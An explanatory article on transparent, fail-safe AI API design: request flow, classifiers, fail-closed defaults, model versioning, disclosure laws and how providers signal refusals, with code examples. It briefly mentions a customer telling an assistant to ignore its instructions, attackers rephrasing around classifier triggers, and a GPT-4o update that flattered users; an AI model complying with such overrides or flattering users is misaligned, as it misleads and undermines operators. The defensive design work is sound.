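# Transparent APIs and fail-safe endpoints for AI systems

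## How an AI interface works, and what transparent and fail-safe mean

An AI model of the kind behind chatbots consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and software that uses them to turn one text into another. Few people who use such a model have a copy of it. Instead, an organisation such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, called the provider, keeps the weights on servers it runs, and users send text to those servers and get text back. The application programming interface, or API, is the set of rules that specify what a request must contain, what a response will contain, and what the provider returns when something goes wrong. An endpoint is an address at which the provider's servers accept requests for a model and return responses. The caller is whoever sends the requests. A caller can be a person but is more often a company's program, and the company's customers may not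 know which provider's model they are using.

Serving a model this way gives the provider control that it would lose if customers ran the weights themselves. CSIRO's *RAI Governance via APIs*, a design pattern from Australia's national science agency, recommends it because users who can only send requests have a hard time altering the system or taking it apart to get round a restriction. The agency also lists drawbacks, including slower responses and dependence on the cloud platform. Callers see only what the server returns, so if the provider changes the model, they find out only from a notice or by testing for it.

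A transparent API gives callers information they can act on about the model and its responses. When something fails or someone breaks the rules, a fail-safe endpoint switches to a state that does little harm.

### One request, from key to log

Suppose a small company sells a backup program and has a support assistant on its help page. The assistant is a simple program that adds the company's instructions to a customer's question and sends both to a provider's endpoint. A customer writes that she has read about a security flaw in version 4.2, and asks whether her computers are at risk and how an attacker would use the flaw. These are ordinary questions, but an attacker would also ask the second one, and the text alone does not show whether the person asking intends an attack.

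Providers differ in the details, and some run two of the steps below at once, but the request goes roughly like this:

1. Authentication. The company's program attaches a secret key, and the server looks up the account that owns it. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a tutorial from 1975, separated two acts that happen here. To authenticate is to verify the identity of whoever makes a request; to authorize is to grant that party access to something. The key identifies the company and tells the provider nothing about the customer. Gaps like that can matter a good deal. In June 2026, as Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, recounts, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, and the company, which could not sort its users by nationality, withdrew both from everyone.
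2. Input check. Software examines the question before the model answers it, often with a classifier, a model that scores text for a kind of harm. A question about exploiting a flaw may well score high. The result can be a refusal, meaning a response that declines the request, or a fallback, in which the endpoint passes the request to another, usually less capable, model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 went on public release in June 2026 behind classifiers of this sort, which according to Perez diverted requests touching cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.
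3. Generation. The model produces its answer in fragments of words, or tokens, each drawn from probabilities that depend on all the text so far. The same question can therefore get different answers on different days. If the company has connected the model to other software, the output may also contain a tool call, a request that this software perform an action such as running a search. A model that carries out a task over many steps in this way is an agent.
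4. Output check. A harmless-looking question can draw a harmful answer, so a second check examines what the model wrote. Many endpoints send text out while the model is still producing it, and then this check may come to its verdict after the customer has read the first lines.
5. Response. The server returns the answer with some data about it, such as the name of the model and the reason why generation ended.
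6. Log. The provider stores a record of the exchange, and a sensible caller keeps its own.

The log does not stop anything as it happens. Saltzer and Schroeder considered whether a reliable record of a break-in could replace prevention, and compared it to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy cabinet, where a thief can take the contents but the owner will see the damage. They doubted this would work for computers, because a clever attacker can undo the damage and alter the records. That is harder when the provider and the company each keep their own log.

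### Defined behaviour

Nobody can detect a violation without a statement of what the assistant may do. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) defines a failure as a departure from specified or expected behaviour, and notes that a system can tolerate faults only where its requirements are clear enough for someone to recognise an error. Defined behaviour is what a system may do according to a written policy, an output format or a set of permissions, and the support assistant has all three.

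Its written policy has two layers. The provider's terms forbid help with attacks on other people's computers. The company's instructions tell the model to discuss only the company's products, to state which versions a flaw affects and how to update, and to leave out how an attack works. Both layers are written in ordinary language, and applying them takes judgement. For example, the model and the classifiers have to decide whether "an attacker would need access to your network" is a fair warning or the start of instructions for an attack, and they will sometimes get such decisions wrong.

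The output format is stricter. The company's program expects each answer in JSON, a common notation for data, with four named fields:

```
{
  "affected": true,
  "fixed_in": "4.3",
  "answer": "Version 4.2 has this flaw. Please install 4.3 today.",
  "hand_to_human": false
}
```

Many providers can enforce such a format during generation. Before the model's software picks each token, it strikes out every candidate that would break the format, so a completed answer always has the right fields with the right types of value. But the following answer passes the same test:

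```
{
  "affected": false,
  "fixed_in": "4.1",
  "answer": "Version 4.2 is safe. You do not need to do anything.",
  "hand_to_human": false
}
```

Here the customer stays exposed, and no format check will detect this, because the format constrains only the shape of the answer. A designer can narrow the content somewhat by listing the permitted values. For example, a field that accepts only true or false cannot hold attack code, and the program could require "fixed_in" to name a release that exists. But a permitted value can still be wrong, and the "answer" field accepts any text, including working attack instructions.

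Permissions determine which actions the assistant can take. It may search the public help articles and open a support ticket, but it may not read other customers' records or send e-mail. Ordinary software checks every tool call against this list before the call runs, and nothing in the model's output can change the list. Even perfectly enforced permissions don't make the assistant's answers true, so it can still wrongly tell the customer that version 4.2 is safe.

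Bloomfield and Rushby would rely mostly on components like the permission check. They consider it infeasible at present to show that an AI component is free of faults, because its developers arrive at its behaviour by experiment and cannot inspect how it works in enough detail. They would instead place little trust in the component and put simpler guards around it. A guard that itself uses AI, such as a classifier, needs a simpler guard of its own, and so on until the last guard is conventional software that engineers can verify. Bloomfield and Rushby also call on AI developers to provide suitable APIs, since a company can hardly build guards around a model whose interface provides nothing the guards can use.

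### Transparency as information a caller can act on

Transparency is the most popular principle in AI ethics and one of the vaguest. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, cite a survey that found it in 73 of 84 sets of guidelines, and complain that each set defines it differently. For an interface, it is enough to define transparency narrowly, as information that a caller can act on. If the response includes the name of the model that produced it, the backup company can compare the name with the model it ordered. If the response indicates that a filter stopped the answer, the company's program can pass the customer to a member of staff.

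None of this requires anyone to understand how the model works. Why the weights produced one sentence and not another is a research question, and Winfield and colleagues concede that this kind of transparency may be very difficult to design into systems built on neural networks. But the conventional software around the model can supply most of the facts a caller needs, such as which weights the server loaded, which checks ran, and what the endpoint did with the result. The opacity of neural networks is therefore no reason for a provider to withhold these facts.

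IEEE, the professional body for engineers, has a formal standard for transparency, 7001-2021, *Transparency of Autonomous Systems*, which was approved in December 2021 and published the following March (IEEE, 2022). The draft that Winfield and colleagues describe defines transparency as the transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of the system's behaviour, and meaningful to that stakeholder. Explainability is the part of transparency that non-experts can understand. The draft names five groups of stakeholders: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale from 0 to 5, and an assessor decides whether the system demonstrably has the property required at each level. The scale for the public starts with a system that identifies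 itself as a machine, and the one for certifiers starts with documents that show how the manufacturer tested the product.

The standard covers chatbots, but IEEE's scope statement excludes the transparency of one system to another. This limits its use for APIs, where the caller is usually a program. The support assistant could score well for transparency to the customer who reads its answers and still return nothing the company's software can parse. IEEE also gives designers no advice on how to reach a given level of transparency. The standard is therefore more useful for asking whom an endpoint is transparent to than for specifying its responses.

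### Safe states, and failing closed or open

A safe state is the condition that designers want a system to enter when something goes wrong, because it does the least harm. For a train, the safe state is a standstill. Bloomfield and Rushby classify failures as safe or unsafe by their consequences, so a halted train is a safe failure and a crash is an unsafe one. They note that a safe failure still has a downside, which in this case is that the passengers are late.

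A system fails closed if it blocks a request or action when a safety check cannot run. For example, a valve on a pipe of hazardous liquid fails closed if a spring shuts it when the power goes out. A system fails open if it lets the request or action through instead. Emergency exits in American workplaces must fail open. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) prohibits any device or alarm on an exit door that could restrict emergency use if it fails.

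Suppose the classifier in step 2 crashes. If the endpoint fails closed, no customer of the backup company gets an answer, including the many who only want to restore a file. If it fails open, questions about attacks go straight to the model. Failing closed looks like the better choice for this company because its staff can take over. It would be a worse choice for a service that people in danger rely on, where getting no answer is itself harmful. A system can also fail open for searches of the help pages and fail closed for anything that changes a customer's account. The law leaves most of this to the designer. The EU's AI Act requires that high-risk systems can halt "in a safe state", by a stop button or something similar, but Perez finds that such rules rarely settle what counts as a safe state.

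Both the practice and the word "fail-safe" owe much to railway brakes. On 12 June 1889 an excursion train stalled on a hill near Armagh, in Ireland, and the crew divided it, leaving ten vehicles on the slope. The driver could brake every carriage from the engine, but the brakes needed a vacuum to press them on, so they released when the crew divided the train. The rear handbrake did not hold, and the carriages ran back down the hill into the next train, killing eighty people. In an automatic brake, the vacuum holds the brakes off, so a leak or a parted coupling applies them. An Act of the same year empowered the government to order brakes that apply themselves whenever their continuity fails. *Fail-safe provisions in braking and application to A.P.T* (Peacock, 1968), a British Rail research paper, cites that requirement and remarks that nobody had ever defined "fail-safe" precisely.

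Saltzer and Schroeder brought the idea to computer security under the name "fail-safe defaults", and credited it to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965. The principle is that a system should deny access by default and allow it only with explicit permission. They argued that an error in a mechanism that grants permission tends to cause a refusal, which somebody soon complains about, while an error in a mechanism that lists exclusions tends to let someone in, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

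One line of code can determine whether an endpoint is fail-safe. Suppose one rule blocks an answer if a check returns *harmful*, and another releases it only if the check returns *harmless*. The rules have the same effect when the check returns either verdict. If the check times out and returns nothing, the first rule releases the answer, while the second, fail-safe rule withholds it.

The principle works well for tool permissions, since a company can list the few actions it allows, but it works badly for language, because no one can list every acceptable sentence. Content checks therefore mostly look for what the policy forbids, and they let through harms that their designers did not think of. Failing closed protects against a check that does not run, but not against one that runs and gets the answer wrong.

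IEEE published standard 7009-2024, *Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, in July 2024. It sets a technical baseline of methods and tools for building and using fail-safe mechanisms (IEEE, 2024). Its scope does not mention chatbots or APIs. When the project began, IEEE promised procedures for measuring, testing and certifying how safely a system fails, but the published scope no longer includes them. A provider's reference to 7009 should therefore not by itself be treated as a certificate.

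### Why each measure needs the other

Information about a danger does not prevent it. According to Hansard, the record of the British Parliament, a member asked six days after the Armagh rail collision about the automatic brakes that inspectors had recommended since 1877, in reports on many hundred accidents. Another member asked whether an inspector had told the railway company eleven years earlier that an automatic brake would have prevented a similar collision on its line. The excursion train at Armagh still ran with the old brake. A provider that publishes an accurate account of how its model helps attackers, but changes nothing at the endpoint, is in much the same position as those inspectors.

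An endpoint that stops a request without reporting why fails in a less obvious way. Suppose the input check blocks the customer's question about version 4.2. If the endpoint returns a general server error, the company's program will treat it as an outage, retry, and then tell her that the service is down, while engineers look for a fault that does not exist. If the endpoint returns a polite refusal formatted as a normal answer, the program will mark the question as resolved, and she will never learn that she needs to update. If a weaker model replies under the stronger model's name, the company may pass on a poor answer with more confidence than it deserves. The program can refer the question to a person only if the response includes a distinct signal that a safety check intervened.

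Deciding how much the signal should reveal is harder. Saltzer and Schroeder held that a protection mechanism should be secure even if attackers know its design, relying only on secret keys, which are easier to guard. A classifier has no key, and someone who learns exactly which phrase triggered it can rewrite the phrase and try again. A provider therefore has reason to report that a check stopped the request, which is enough for the backup company, but withhold the exact trigger.

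## What providers disclose before an interface is used

The company with the backup program can read a good deal about the model behind its assistant before the assistant sends any requests. Large providers publish an API reference, a list of model versions with retirement dates, a usage policy, a description of how they want the model to behave, and a report of its test results. The API reference is more dependable than the description of behaviour, because ordinary software enforces the reference, while the description only records what the provider was aiming for in training.

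### API references and model versions

The API reference documents the interface's rules for requests, responses and errors. A programmer can use it to build a company's assistant and will soon notice any mistake in the reference, because the server rejects requests that break the interface's rules. The company can learn almost nothing from it about what the model will write in the "answer" field.

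Providers can change even these rules. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, API version 2026-10-21 removed the temperature setting, which controlled how randomly the model chose each token. Requests that still include it return an error. The backup company can no longer set the temperature to zero so that the same question nearly always gets the same answer. Anthropic suggests guiding the model with instructions instead. OpenAI's *Changelog* is a running list of such changes, with three entries for the first week of November 2026.

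The company can use the list of versions to see which model will answer. A pinned version, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, is an identifier, often including a date, that is meant to refer to one fixed set of weights. A moving alias, such as gpt-5.1-chat-latest, refers to whichever version the provider currently assigns to it. With an alias, the company gets improvements without doing anything, but the assistant may also start explaining attacks in more detail than it did when the staff tested it. Test results for a pinned version stay valid for longer, but they can still become outdated, because the provider can change the classifiers around the model or the software that runs it without changing the identifier.

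A model's name does not always show whether it is pinned to one version. Anthropic's claude-opus-4-5 was a second name for claude-opus-4-5-20251101. Newer models such as claude-opus-5-5 appear in Anthropic's list without a date, so a caller has to look up whether the name is fixed. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer asked whether the alias gpt-5-mini would keep working after the dated version shut down, and which model it would then refer to. OpenAI now lists both names with the same shutdown date, 11 December 2026.

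Pinning lasts only until the provider retires the model. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. It gave 60 days for Claude Opus 4.5, announcing on 23 November that it would retire the model on 22 January 2027. OpenAI promises six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants, and as little as two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. Its API also returns an optional shutdown date for each model, so the backup company's program can check every night and warn the staff. Cloud platforms can set their own retirement dates, as Amazon Bedrock does for Claude models, so a company that uses Claude through Amazon has to check Amazon's list.

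Once Anthropic has retired a model, requests to it fail with a "not found" error. This is safer than silently switching to another model, which would leave a customer running a model it had never tested. But if a company uses the retired model to answer questions on its help page and nobody there has read the retirement notice, the page will stop answering on the day the model is retired.

Neither provider's list is a good record of what it said earlier. Anthropic's entry for Claude 1, which it retired in November 2024, now recommends a replacement with an October 2025 date in its identifier. A reply to the forum post listed gpt-5.5 as the replacement for GPT-5, but OpenAI's list now has gpt-6.1-sol. Anthropic's history also covers only planned retirements, and has no entry for the two models Anthropic withdrew in June 2026 after the government order that Perez describes. A company that may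 later need to prove what a provider promised should keep dated copies of these lists.

### Usage policies, behaviour specifications and system cards

The usage policy contains the provider's rules for callers, including a ban on attacking other people's computers. The backup company learns from it that it could lose its account if its customers break the rules through the assistant. The policy does not show whether the model or a classifier would stop them, or how often the provider acts on violations.

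A behaviour specification describes how the provider intends its model to behave. OpenAI has published its Model Spec since May 2024, and Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. The backup company would read these to learn what the model should do when instructions conflict, for example when a customer tells the assistant to ignore the company's ban on explaining attacks. The Model Spec ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's, so the ban should hold. Neither document states how often the model departs from it. OpenAI concedes in the Model Spec that its production models do not yet fully reflect it. When Anthropic released the constitution, it called training models to follow it an ongoing technical challenge and promised to be open about departures, for instance in system cards.

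A system card is a report the provider publishes with a new model, describing the model's abilities, the dangers the provider tested for, and the safeguards it added. It is the only one of these documents that includes measurements of the model's behaviour. But the provider chose the tests, ran most of them itself, and used its own questions rather than the backup company's. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) found that companies often publish too little about their evaluations for outsiders to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data, and a model can do well on questions it has already seen without being any better on new ones.

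### What Anthropic publishes about Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5, the model that went on public release in June 2026 behind classifiers, is a fair example, since it remains available although Anthropic has brought out versions 5.1 and 5.2. A prospective caller can read:

- the identifier, claude-fable-5, and its status, which is active, with retirement not before 9 June 2027;
- the API reference, and a list of settings that Anthropic has withdrawn;
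- the usage policy that applies to Anthropic's customers in general;
- the constitution, which covers Anthropic's mainline models and not this one in particular;
- a system card from June 2026, which Fable 5 shares with Claude Mythos 5;
- a general commitment to preserve the weights of retired models.

The retirement date is the earliest possible one, so the model may well last longer. Anthropic listed Claude Haiku 4.5 as retiring no sooner than 15 October 2026, and it was still active in early December.

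Of the six items, only the identifier, the dates and the system card are specific to this model. The backup company cannot learn from any of the six what share of its customers' questions the classifiers will divert to a weaker model. It could estimate that share by sending a few hundred old support questions through the endpoint and counting how many are diverted. The estimate would hold until Anthropic next adjusted the classifiers.

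### Legal duties and their dates

Until recently, providers published all this by choice. Several laws now require parts of it:

| Law | Information | Recipients | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 and Annex XII | Model documentation; summary of training content | Companies building on the model; regulators on request; the public, for the summary | 2 August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Notice that a person faces an AI; marks and labels on AI-made content | People who use the system or see its output | 2 August 2026; for marks on systems already on the market, 2 December 2026 |
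| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Instructions for use of high-risk systems | Organisations that use the system | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework; report on each new frontier model; serious incidents | The public; a state office, for incidents | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety framework; serious incidents | The public; a state office, for incidents | 1 January 2027 |

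The AI Act uses "provider" more broadly than people in the industry do. Whoever puts an AI system on the market under their own name is a provider of that system, so the backup company is a provider even though another firm runs the model.

The text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page requires the model's provider to give companies like this one documentation that gives them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. The minimum contents, listed in the European Commission's *Annex XII*, include the intended tasks, the acceptable use policy, the architecture and number of parameters, the formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs, and the sources of the training data. The list doesn't include refusals, filters or error rates, so a provider could complete every item and the backup company could still be unable to predict when the endpoint will decline a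 question. The company could argue that "limitations" must include such things. Since July 2026 it has been able to make that argument through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), which accepts complaints from firms that believe a model's provider has broken these rules.

Providers can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025. Its transparency chapter comes with a Model Documentation Form, which covers the model's properties, distribution, licence, intended uses, training, data, computing power and energy use. The form marks each item as intended for the EU's AI Office, national authorities or companies building on the model. Most of the detail on training goes only to regulators, and only if they ask. Signatories also agree to answer customers' requests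 for further information within 14 days in normal circumstances. The code encourages them to consider publishing some of the documented information, but does not require it.

According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, people must be told from the start of the first interaction that they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. The backup company has this duty because its assistant talks to customers directly. The duty doesn't cover systems that only exchange data with other machines. Generated text must also carry a machine-readable mark, with exceptions for source code, very short strings and output that no human sees. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. A customer who reads the notice knows that software wrote the answer about version 4.2, but the notice doesn't help them judge whether the answer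 is right.

The European Commission's *Article 13* has the most useful list of disclosures for a caller. Instructions for a high-risk system must state the accuracy users can expect, the circumstances that could reduce it, and the risks from foreseeable misuse. They must also describe human oversight measures and, where relevant, how to collect and read the logs. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that high-risk systems include those for employment, education, migration and access to essential services, so a help-page assistant would not normally count.

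These rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to December 2027 for such uses and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, partly because the technical standards were late. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that a system already on the market by the new date comes under the rules only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company could therefore launch software for sorting job applications in November 2027, leave its design unchanged, and never have to give private employers these instructions.

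The American laws concern much larger dangers than a wrong answer about version 4.2. SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. With each new model of that size, they must publish a report on its intended uses and the restrictions on them. Developers with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments in the report and publish a framework for managing that risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars in damage. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, amended to resemble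 SB 53, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to receive the reports.

### How much companies disclose in practice

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities compile, is the main attempt to measure these disclosures. Its latest edition, from December 2025, has 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators. Of these, 34 concern the resources that went into the model, 30 the model itself, and 36 its use after release. Each indicator has written criteria for meeting it. Companies may submit a report on themselves, and the researchers compile one for those that don't.

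The 13 companies in the Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 40.69 out of 100 on average. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta scored in the middle, and Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, how people use the models, and how that use affects the economy. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that six companies, including OpenAI and Google, scored zero on basic model information, such as size and architecture. Annex XII of the EU AI Act requires providers to disclose size and architecture only to companies that build on the model, so a provider can comply with the law and still score zero on this information.

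The average had been 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. Part of the fall since 2024 is due to the researchers changing the indicators in 2025 and making several of them harder to satisfy, but part is a real loss of openness. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 and no longer does. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell from 74 percent to 30 percent, and companies that prepare their own reports tend to score higher.

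The total score is a poor guide to choosing an endpoint because every indicator counts equally. Disclosing water use in training counts as much as publishing permitted and prohibited behaviours. The backup company would do better to check the few indicators that affect it, such as the versioning protocol, the change log and the process for enforcing the usage policy. The scores also become outdated quickly. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) covers models including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in June 2026, and o3 shuts down on 11 December.

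### Whether disclosure keeps behaviour within bounds

One argument for disclosure is that a published promise gives everyone something to compare the provider's conduct with. On this argument, callers notice departures and complain or leave, regulators may act, and the provider keeps its promise because it expects these responses.

Disclosure works best when the promise is exact and anyone can check it. OpenAI, for example, promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models. On 14 October 2026, it announced that GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027, three months later. OpenAI may have a good reason for the shorter notice, such as now classifying GPT-4.1 differently or relying on its exception for safety and compliance, but the notice doesn't include one. A customer with a contract at stake can still compare the dates with the promise and ask OpenAI about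 the difference.

A promise about behaviour is much harder to check. Suppose the backup company sends the model 300 requests for attack instructions, and the model declines them all. A model that complies with one such request in a hundred would still pass this test about one time in twenty (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). If attackers sent it 10,000 requests in a year, it would comply with about a hundred. The company's requests are probably also easier to decline than an attacker's, so the model could comply with attackers more often than that.

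A published specification had some use in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter its users and agree with them too readily. The Model Spec already ruled out sycophancy, which made it hard for OpenAI to defend the flattery as a matter of taste. Users complained, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. The specification had not prevented the behaviour, and users would probably have complained without it.

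A specification describes how the provider intends the model to behave. Training the model to behave that way is imperfect, and the document has no effect on what a given set of weights will do. By contrast, the permission check runs on every tool call the assistant makes. The provider can also rewrite the specification to match the model, which makes the two agree without improving the model's behaviour.

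Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework faces a fine of up to a million dollars per violation. The fine is a stronger reason to comply than embarrassment, though a million dollars is not much to companies of this size. It may also encourage them to write vaguer frameworks, because a vague commitment is harder to break. The fine does not apply to behaviour specifications, which no law in the table requires a provider to publish or follow.

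### What providers withhold, and who could see it

Providers withhold details mainly for competitive and security reasons. A rival could use an account of the training data or the architecture to copy a model that cost a great deal to develop. An attacker could use a classifier's threshold or a list of failed tests, just as they could use the exact trigger of a refusal. Both reasons are legitimate, and the laws accept them. Article 53 lets providers protect trade secrets in what they disclose to customers, and SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

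Material that a provider has reasons not to publish can still be shown to a regulator or auditor in confidence. Much of the law already works this way. The European Commission can request a model's full technical documentation, including test results, and must keep it confidential. A developer that redacts a document under SB 53 must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the secret allows, and keep the complete version for five years. Secrecy is therefore a weak reason for showing the material to nobody.

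Providers give the confidential documentation to the AI Office only on request, and somebody there needs the time and skill to read it. The European Parliament and Council urged the Commission to give the office enough staff and money. Confidential access also does not help the backup company directly. A regulator who learns that a classifier misses one attack in ten cannot tell the company, which has to trust the regulator to act.

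Providers also have less reason for secrecy than they sometimes suggest. A competitor learns nothing of value from knowing a retirement date, whether an identifier is pinned, or that a classifier has changed. An overall rate of mistaken refusals gives an attacker little help. The backup company would use these facts most.

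## What each response reports

Once the endpoint has handled the customer's question about version 4.2, the backup company's program has to decide whether to show her the result, try again or bring in a member of staff. It first receives an HTTP status code, a three-digit number at the start of every web response. A code of 200 means the request succeeded, codes in the 400s mean something was wrong with the request, and codes in the 500s mean the server failed. The answer and the data about it follow in the body of the response.

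Providers use different codes for a request that the server handled correctly but a safety check declined. A program written for one provider's format can therefore misread another's.

### Four formats for a refusal

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says that a classifier's refusal arrives as a normal response with the code 200. Google's *Safety settings* says that the Interactions API returns an error for every block. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, and its *Content filtering overview* says that the service returns an error for a blocked prompt but a success for a blocked answer. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that OpenAI returns an error for suspected cyberattacks, and that this error can arrive after the answer has begun.

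| Interface | Status code | Field to read | Reason given | Partial output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Messages API | 200 | stop_reason, with the value "refusal" | One of five policy areas, or null | The caller may already have some, and should discard it |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity checks | An error code, or 200 if a stream has already begun | The error's code, "cyber_policy" | Only the code itself | Some text may arrive before the error |
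| Google, Interactions API | 400; in a stream, an error event | The error's code | "safety", "jailbreak", "prohibited_content" or "blocklist" | Google does not return the blocked content |
| Microsoft, Azure OpenAI | 400 for a prompt, 200 for an answer | The error's code or finish_reason, both with the value "content_filter" | Severity for each kind of harm, if the caller has switched this on | Usually none, but a stream may already have delivered some |

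The status code is least useful when the endpoint streams its answer. The server sends the code before the model has finished, so an answer that a classifier stops in its tenth line still arrives with a 200. Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes two ways to check a streamed answer. By default, Microsoft holds back each chunk of text until the filter has checked it. With the asynchronous filter, text goes out immediately, and Microsoft guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending passage. That is roughly 170 words, enough for a working attack command. The program that called the endpoint would then have to remove text that the customer may already have copied from the screen.

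OpenAI's cyber_policy code is ambiguous. For most customers, it means OpenAI has temporarily cut off access after repeated suspicious traffic. For customers whose prompts OpenAI has agreed not to store, it can also mean OpenAI stopped a single request. Rephrasing the question may help if OpenAI stopped one request, but not if it has cut off access.

Even one provider can have several formats. According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, a blocked answer on Google's enterprise platform comes back with its text cleared and a finishReason such as "SAFETY". In the response format in OpenAI's *Cancel a response*, a response can be incomplete because of a content filter, and a message can contain an item of type "refusal" instead of text. AWS's *MessageStopEvent* lists the stop reasons "guardrail_intervened" and "content_filtered" for Amazon's cloud platform. The documentation can also be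 wrong. In *Responses, Bug*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer showed an error event whose structure differed from the documented one, with a null where the error code should have been.

The formats also differ in how much they reveal about the check. Google's enterprise platform returns a probability score and a severity score for each kind of harm. In Google's example of a blocked answer, dangerous content scores 0.95 for probability and 0.43 for severity. Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)* describes four severity levels, from safe to high, and a true-or-false value for whether the filter acted. Such details help callers find faults. Cohen (2025), in *Content Filters Not Working in Azure openAI Service*, complained that Azure blocked some prompts with images despite a configuration that turned every filter off. The error included the reason, a "high" rating for violence.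 But scores also give an attacker more guidance than the name of a policy area, such as "cyber", does.

None of these classifier signals appears when the model itself declines. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that such a refusal is ordinary text. The program receives a 200 status code and has no field to check for a refusal. The company can instruct the model to set "hand_to_human" to true whenever it declines, but this works only if the model follows the instruction.

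### One Anthropic refusal, field by field

Suppose the company uses Claude Fable 5, and a classifier flags the customer's question before the model has written anything. Leaving out two fields that are the same in every message, the program receives something like this:

```
{
  "id": "msg_01Kd93",
  "model": "claude-fable-5",
  "stop_reason": "refusal",
  "stop_details": {
    "category": "cyber",
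    "explanation": "Declined: possible help with a cyberattack.",
    "type": "refusal"
  },
  "content": [],
  "usage": { "output_tokens": 0, "input_tokens": 388 }
}
```

- The id identifies this response, and the company should save it.
- The model field contains the name of the model that produced the returned message. If another model had answered after Fable 5 declined, its name would be here instead.
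- The stop_reason is the field that the program should check. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven values, including "end_turn" for a finished answer and "max_tokens" for one that reached the length limit.
- The stop_details object describes the refusal, and is null for every other stop reason.
- The content is empty because the classifier acted before any output. After a refusal in mid-stream it could contain the beginning of an answer.
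- The usage object counts the tokens that the model read and wrote.

Anthropic does not charge for this refusal, because it came before any output and its category is "cyber". It does charge for refusals before any output in the categories for biology, help with building competing models, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. Anthropic says it measures few false positives in these categories, meaning harmless requests that the classifier flags. The list of charges is therefore a rough guide to which classifiers produce more false positives, and the cybersecurity classifier seems to be one of them.

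When a refusal does not match any of the named policy areas, the category and explanation are both null. Anthropic calls the null category a normal, permanent value, so a program gains nothing by waiting for another one. A null is also better than a label that doesn't fit, which would send the company's staff looking for the wrong problem. But a program that checks the category to detect refusals will miss these cases.

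The explanation is for people to read, and Anthropic warns that the wording may change. A program that searched it for the word "cyberattack" would work until Anthropic rewrote the sentence, and would then stop recognising refusals without producing an error. Google's errors also pair a message for people with a code for programs, and Google advises programmers to base their logic on the error code.

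### A program that mistakes a refusal for an answer

A programmer in a hurry might write this:

```
reply = send(question)

if reply.status == 200:
    show(reply.text)
    mark_resolved()
else:
    retry_later()
```

When Fable 5's classifier declines the question, the status is 200, so the program shows the customer an empty box and marks her question as resolved. The staff are unlikely to notice, because monitoring that counts errors does not count refusals. If the company sends old questions in a batch, a set of requests for later processing, Anthropic marks the refused ones as "succeeded". A 200 also does not guarantee that the complete body will arrive. In *200 OK from /v1/responses but body times out (UND_ERR_BODY_TIMEOUT)*, a developer reported that OpenAI's server frequently returned a 200 and the body then timed out.

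The corrected program checks the stop reason as well:

```
reply = send(question)
save_to_log(reply)

if reply.status != 200:
    if reply.error_code in POLICY_CODES:
        pass_to_staff("blocked")
    else:
        retry_later()
else if reply.stop_reason == "refusal":
    count_refusal(reply.category or "unnamed")
    pass_to_staff("blocked")
else if reply.stop_reason == "end_turn" and fits_format(reply.text):
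    show(reply.text)
    mark_resolved()
else:
    pass_to_staff("no complete answer")
```

POLICY_CODES lists codes such as "cyber_policy" and "safety", which the company would need if it also used other providers. A policy that blocks a request will usually block it again, so the program retries only ordinary faults. A full version would also handle tool calls, and it would hold back streamed text until the stop reason arrived, which would make the customer wait longer for the first line.

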